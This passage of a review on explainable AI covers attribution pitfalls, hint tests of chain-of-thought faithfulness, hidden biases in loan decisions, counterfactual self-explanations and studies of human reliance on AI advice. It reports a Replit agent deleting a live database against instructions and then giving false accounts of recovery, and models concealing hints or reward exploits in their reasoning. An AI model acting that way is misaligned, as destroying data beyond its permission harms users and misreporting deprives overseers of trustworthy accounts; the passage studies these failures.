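An attribution can also be right about the model and still mislead people about the world. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a simple case. Suppose a model has to predict $y$ from two inputs:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The disturbance $d$ is unrelated to $y$. The best model is $x_1-x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. If $y$ is 3 and $d$ is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5. With a baseline of zero for both, SHAP and integrated gradients give $x_1$ a contribution of +8 and $x_2$ a contribution of −5. Yet $x_2$ alone does not help predict $y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*, because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input.

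The −5 is faithful because the model does subtract $x_2$. Changing only that input from 5 to 6 lowers the output from 3 to 2. But the −5 misleads a reader who takes it to mean that $x_2$ is a sign of a low $y$, because if the disturbance itself rises from 5 to 6, both inputs rise and the prediction stays at 3.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age then gets a score, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease, or that the model is faulty for using it. Similarly, a high score for race or sex may mean that the model is only using it to correct another input.

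According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and common versions of SHAP can all give importance to suppressors. They want a non-zero score to guarantee that the input is statistically related to the outcome. That rule would suit a scientist looking for causes of a disease, but not a developer who wants to know what the model computes, because a score of zero for $x_2$ would hide half the formula. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance, an input's influence on the model's decision and its statistical relation to the outcome. Many users assume that one implies the other.

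Readable models don't avoid the problem. The formula $x_1-x_2$ could hardly be simpler, and its weight on $x_2$ is just as easy to misread.

### Was the decision wrong?

An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs evidence about their own case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular methods don't provide it, even when people combine them with common sense. The paper examines LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient for the decision.

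Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would increase the chance of approval. This makes no sense, so the model is probably inaccurate for some applicants like this one, but the refusal may still be correct. Or suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £1 more. Two nearly identical people should get the same decision, so one decision is probably wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

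The researchers name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards. Other models with equally good support might reach a different decision about the applicant. The bank might have used false information, and correcting it would change the outcome. Or the bank might have overlooked a fact that would overturn the decision, such as a signed contract for a better job. An attribution can help someone notice false information, such as the income the clerk mistyped, but it can't prove that the information is false.

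The explanation may also come from the party whose decision the applicant is disputing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a model's owner can manipulate explanations for its own ends, for example to make a biased decision look innocent.

### How reviewers recommend testing explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted these into 41 groups. The field has no standard procedure for choosing among these measures. The review recommends measuring faithfulness separately from how well people understand an explanation. Experiments with users remain the best test of whether explanations help. Researchers who show only a few heatmaps may pick the ones that make their method look good.

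Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first define the question an explanation should answer, then test methods on artificial data for which they know the correct answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) did this for tabular data and found no method that was best in all conditions. The paper recommends that software show users which attribution method it used and how accurate that method was in tests, so that users don't have to choose a method by reputation. Success on artificial data does not guarantee success on a bank's model, which may have correlated inputs and shortcuts that the test data lacked. The bank can check an important attribution by changing the inputs it highlights and rerunning the model.

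## Do a model's own words show why it decided?

Researchers can test a model's explanation in words the same way they test an attribution, by changing the input and rerunning the model. If changing something the explanation doesn't mention reverses the decision, the explanation left out something that mattered. Most evidence on self-explanations comes from such experiments.

### Planting a hint

In an example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), a multiple-choice question asks which culture people once called the temple-mound builders, and the model correctly picks the Mississippian. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to it. A second language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it cites the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. One response stated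 that Mississippian seemed to fit best, but that the professor's choice deserved respect. Another stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds and never mentioned the professor.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint. If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning admits the hint in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%. Models also change 1% to 5% of their answers through random variation or sensitivity to wording, so Chua and Evans used hints that changed more answers than that. As further precautions, *CRoS* (2026) uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and it always hints at a wrong answer. The open-ended format makes the model unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

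Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 with models such as GPT-3.5. In one of their hints, which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reproduces, a user suggested an answer and then asked for the model's opinion. Another hint was the order of the answer options. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reordering the options changed up to 36% of answers, but the explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

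Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When models learned during training to earn rewards by exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

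These rates are low, but older types of model did worse. With the professor hint, Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the training in long reasoning. They suspect this is because R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, whereas developers usually train other models on ratings of the whole response. When they had GPT-4o rate responses, it gave higher ratings to those that left out the hint. Reasoning models still did badly with some hints. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model gave this as the reason for changing its answer.

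Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young scored the reasoning in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. These are the results for half of the models:

| Model | Admitted the hint, keywords and panel | Admitted the hint, Claude as judge |
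|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

With Claude as the judge, Qwen3.5-27B drops from first place among these six models to fourth. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost double the rate Anthropic measured, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A single percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions. The differences between kinds of hint may be more informative. By Claude's judgement, models admitted using a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but admitted following an answer they had supposedly given in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

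Many users see only the final answer, which can leave out influences that the model mentions in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B used these words in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its answers. The figures are rough because a model can use a word such as "source" or "expert" without admitting that the hint influenced it, but such uses alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. An applicant who receives only the model's final letter may be missing reasons that the bank could read in its logs.

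### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A network does many calculations in parallel, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. In their view, reasoning that omits the hint can still report other things that affected the answer.

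They examined explanations from three small models that had failed the hint test. In one check, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, it changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, so the model had been using the reasoning it wrote. In another check, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For that model, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to argue for Hohokam, and that argument might then lead it to choose Hohokam.

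Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Even at 90%, any single explanation may be unlikely to mention the hint. If each had an independent 13% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1-0.87^{16}$, or 89%, but someone who read only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was a label in the question's formatting or a black square beside an option, generating more explanations hardly increased the chance of a mention.

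An incomplete explanation is different from an unfaithful one, but the difference matters less to someone who wants to contest a decision, because the cause the explanation left out may be grounds for a complaint.

### Hidden influences without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers look for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 instruction-trained models and one base model 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. If a model usually gives the same answer to both, it is probably biased towards that answer for that kind of question, whatever reasons it writes.

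For example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its written reasoning placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, its reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and it again answered no, which was wrong. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks reasonable alone, and the change of standard is visible only when the two are compared.

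A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to similar questions leaned the same way. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which could produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. But probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the model had written any reasoning, so the lean cannot have come only from the reasoning.

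*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that better reasoning has almost solved the problem, despite these rates. The paper tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model read 30 inputs for each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or writing style. Software then produced two versions of each application, meant to differ only in one such attribute.

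A single changed decision proves little, because models sometimes change their answers at random. But random changes should go in both directions equally often. Let $D^+$ be the number of applications the model approves only with the attribute, $D^-$ the number it approves only without it, and $N$ the total. The effect is

$$\Delta=\frac{D^+-D^-}{N}$$

If $D^+$ were 130 and $D^-$ were 38, the effect over 2,500 applications would be 92/2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. The researchers reported an attribute as a hidden bias only if the imbalance was too large to be chance, after allowing for the number of attributes tested, and the model's reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the changed decisions.

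Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion rather than a majority one, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem when it refused the applicant, but as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the applicant. Someone who read the refusal would naturally try to reduce their debt. In the loan task, the researchers also found hidden preferences for women in five models, for fluent English in three and for a formal tone in two.

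The effects are small, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, fair or unfair. The software may also have changed more than it should have, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method detected 85% of these biases, but it can't detect a bias that nobody proposes.

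Training in long reasoning didn't seem to help here. QwQ-32B had as many hidden biases in the loan task as a comparable model without that training. Yet Chua and Evans had found that an earlier version of QwQ acknowledged planted hints much more often than its counterpart. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a model that does better on hint tests may not be better at disclosing influences that are part of an ordinary application.

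### Can readers predict the model better?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, look for what explanations reveal instead of what they omit. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
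2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two facts.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first answer and predicts the answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracy without and with the explanation, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

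$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The predictor makes 14 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 20, so the explanations removed 30% of the mistakes. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the predictor makes more mistakes with the explanations than without them.

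The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

An explanation might help simply because it gives good reasons for the answer, whether or not they were the model's own. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer:

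| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning to draw on, so their advantage is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the table also shows that the advantage is small, since other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what a reader learns from a self-explanation, without any access to the computation behind the answer.

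About 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

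Such failures aren't necessarily evidence of hidden prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. Some failures were also due to chance, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, though this is still far above the 35.6% achieved with its explanations.

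Mayne and colleagues think hint tests are losing their value because newer models rarely follow the hints. But Young's hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. Hint tests and the gain also measure different things. Suppose a predictor tries to guess a model's decisions on 100 loan applications. It gets 80 right without explanations, and 86 right after reading that the model gives a lot of weight to debts, so the gain is 0.30. Suppose also that the postcode decided four of the 14 cases the predictor still gets wrong, but no explanation mentions postcodes. A hint test would count only those four cases, and the model would score zero.

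The same explanations can therefore do well on one test and fail the other. A bank that wants a general idea of how its model treats applicants can learn something from reading many explanations. But the four applicants whose postcode decided the outcome need to know why, and their explanations give the wrong reason, with nothing in the wording to distinguish them from the others. Rewarding models for mentioning such influences helps, but mainly with the kinds of influence used in training.

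Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any test based on altered inputs is reliable for language models, because removing a comma can change an answer. This is a good reason to distrust a single changed decision, but it is a weaker objection to the loan study, where random changes would cancel out over thousands of applications.

### Naming the smallest change

A refused applicant may care less about the cause than about what would reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues' software searches for such a change, called a counterfactual, but an applicant could also ask the language model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's answer would be right.

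They used three small tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could put every one of them to the model and find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each input so that it would give the opposite answer, and tested the altered input in a new conversation. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the model's suggestion and $x^*$ is the closest input that really changes the answer, the overshoot is

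$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

where the distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the data. Suppose income is the only input and ranges over £100,000. An applicant earns £30,000 and the model would approve the loan at £45,000. If the model suggests £90,000, the overshoot is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. If it suggests £32,000, the suggestion is invalid, because the model would still refuse.

The seven models made both kinds of mistake. When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the suggestions nearly always worked but were much too large. OpenAI's o3 was right every time, but overshot by an average of 0.42 on house prices. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models suggested changes that were too small.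 On the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. On average, models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Inconsistent answers don't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models often made predictions that didn't match their own counterfactuals.

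Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more positive about large models. They asked ten models to edit film reviews and short descriptions just enough to reverse their own classification. On the reviews, the average success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks may explain the difference. Changing "dull" to "engaging" is an obvious way to reverse a film review, but no single word marks the income at which a model would approve a loan. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked.

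In one attempt to improve the explanations, the researchers had the models list the words that had caused the classification before editing them. For the largest Qwen model, this made the explanations for film reviews more plausible but less faithful. The edits more closely matched the words that people considered important, but reversed the classification only 83% of the time, down from 94%.

Models may improve at this, and these studies tested models that are no longer the leading ones. In the meantime, a bank can check any suggestion by running the model on it.

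### False accounts of a model's own failures

People also ask chatbots to explain mistakes that have already caused harm. The New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real got a false assurance that they were. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin had a similar experience with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions.

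According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent deleted Lemkin's live database although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin also accused it of covering up the incident with made-up reports and user data. When he asked whether he could restore the database, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. The AI Incident Database reproduces his 19 July post reporting that the restoration had worked after all.

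Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Training a model to confess might help if it had information that contradicted its answer, but not otherwise. Either way, a user who believed the false answer might have given up on data that was still there.

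The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It had in fact deleted the data, but Lemkin could not test whether it had panicked, as he had tested its claim about restoring the database. People often write that they panicked after a terrible mistake, so a model trained on human writing could produce the same sentence whatever had caused the deletion. To look for the cause, an engineer would have to read the log of the agent's commands, then rerun the agent on a copy of the database with parts of its instructions changed.

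## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

An engineer can rerun an agent to find out why it deleted a database, but a loan officer or a doctor has to judge a model's advice before acting on it. Supporters of explainable AI have long hoped that people who see the reasons for a recommendation would accept it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. Explanations would then reduce *over-reliance* (accepting a model's output when it is wrong) without making people reject more of its correct output.

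### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Researchers usually test this by giving the same problems to three groups. One works alone, one sees a model's answers, and one sees the answers with explanations. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count how often people accept the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

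| What the officers see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| Advice and explanation | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

With explanations, the officers make four more correct decisions but catch fewer of the model's mistakes. If they accepted every recommendation, they would catch none of the mistakes but would still make 80 correct decisions, more than they make with advice alone.

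Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used models that were more accurate than the people they advised. An explanation that only made people follow the model more often would therefore have raised their accuracy. In a test on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%.

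Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who received the model's advice also saw its confidence, and some saw explanations. For the reviews, these were mostly words that LIME had highlighted. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short arguments using an exam preparation book.

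People judged the beer reviews correctly 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. People and the model did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't improve the results. The overall result was the same for the book reviews and the LSAT. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught participants to rely on it less.

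The researchers also tried explaining the model's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. To correct a mistake, a person has to doubt the model when it is wrong and then solve the problem without it.

### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states took part in a survey with nine patient descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see model predictions with or without heatmaps.

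Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary model's predictions and heatmaps than without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps did not reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could therefore see evidence of the fault, but their accuracy still did not recover. The students who saw LIME highlight snow behind a wolf had an easier task, because they only had to judge whether to trust the classifier, while a clinician who distrusts a prediction still has to make the diagnosis.

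The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions, so it doesn't show that the heatmaps helped. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, which separated the two effects. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

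An average like this can hide opposite effects. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right (73% of cases) but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so its result depends less on any one task or screen design. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$:

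$$g=J\cdot\frac{M_{\text{team}}-M_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

Here $M_{\text{team}}$ is the average score of people working with AI, $M_{\text{base}}$ is the average score they are compared with, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. $J$ corrects for small samples.

People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g=-0.23$). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the second gap would be about 2 points. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

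Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$). In one experiment on bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

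Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and argue that the average hides a benefit. Only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants the correct answer after each case. Where the AI gave explanations, people working with it outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 if they received this feedback, and fell short by 0.31 if they didn't. Feedback may teach people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

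The evidence for this is still weak. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, the margin of error around 0.30 includes zero, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer, and explanations still added nothing. In practice, a bank couldn't give its loan officers such feedback about the applicants it refuses.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g=0.53$). In the few experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g=-0.35$). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone ($p=0.002$).

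This result doesn't show that people caught more mistakes. Newer models may write more useful explanations, but people can beat their unaided score just by following an accurate model's advice more often, as in the loan example. The researchers call the result exploratory because the experiments with and without explanations differed in other ways too.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

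Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers unprompted. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these reasons, whether or not they were faithful. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people submitted the correct answer.

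| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta in both cases. They also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, an explanation reduced the share of people who would have asked one from 65.3% to 27.6%.

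Links made people more accurate in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't open them. The links in the study led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not exist.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half in Brazil. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent.

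The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, which partly explains the low scores. The best form of help depends on how accurate the chatbot is. With half of Theta's answers wrong, overall accuracy was 52.6% with links alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be 69.2% with links alone and 72.1% with explanations alone, although people with explanations would still catch fewer mistakes.

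### Fluent explanations and confidence figures

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a visual pattern. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

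In a second experiment, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. One group had no AI, and the others saw six right answers and four wrong ones from the AI. When the AI was wrong, students who read its written explanation found the correct answer 16.2% of the time (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for students who instead saw the probability the model gave each option.

The gap is large, but a test across all four groups that had AI help gave $p=.055$. If the kind of help made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The groups also got advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities, so some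 students may have seen wrong answers that were easier to reject.

The paper originally had the title *The Persuasion Paradox*. As SmarterArticles (2026), in *When AI Should Not Explain Itself*, reports, its first abstract stated that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". A revision on 18 August 2026 removed the word "persuasion" and concluded that no one form of help works best everywhere. The softer conclusion fits the results better, especially those of a third experiment, in which 80 students answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5:

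| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations did best on every measure, and only they beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Probabilities may have helped less here than in the puzzles because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

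Written explanations did not give people making real decisions the same benefit. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened entries to MIT Solve, a competition for projects that address social problems. An AI's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further.

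### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the best account of why results vary so much. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, often without realising it. In a simple version, let $q$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $v$ the value of correcting it and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

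$$qv>c$$

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by lowering $c$. But if following the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have no more reason to check than before.

The researchers tested this on 731 people with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI usually chose the right exit for 80% of the mazes. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI chose the wrong exit. Drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this over-reliance in the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone. A list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong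 answer.

Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer, rather than one cent, also reduced over-reliance. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, reliably checking its answers earns a person an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower one.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, later reached a similar conclusion. They argued that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer.

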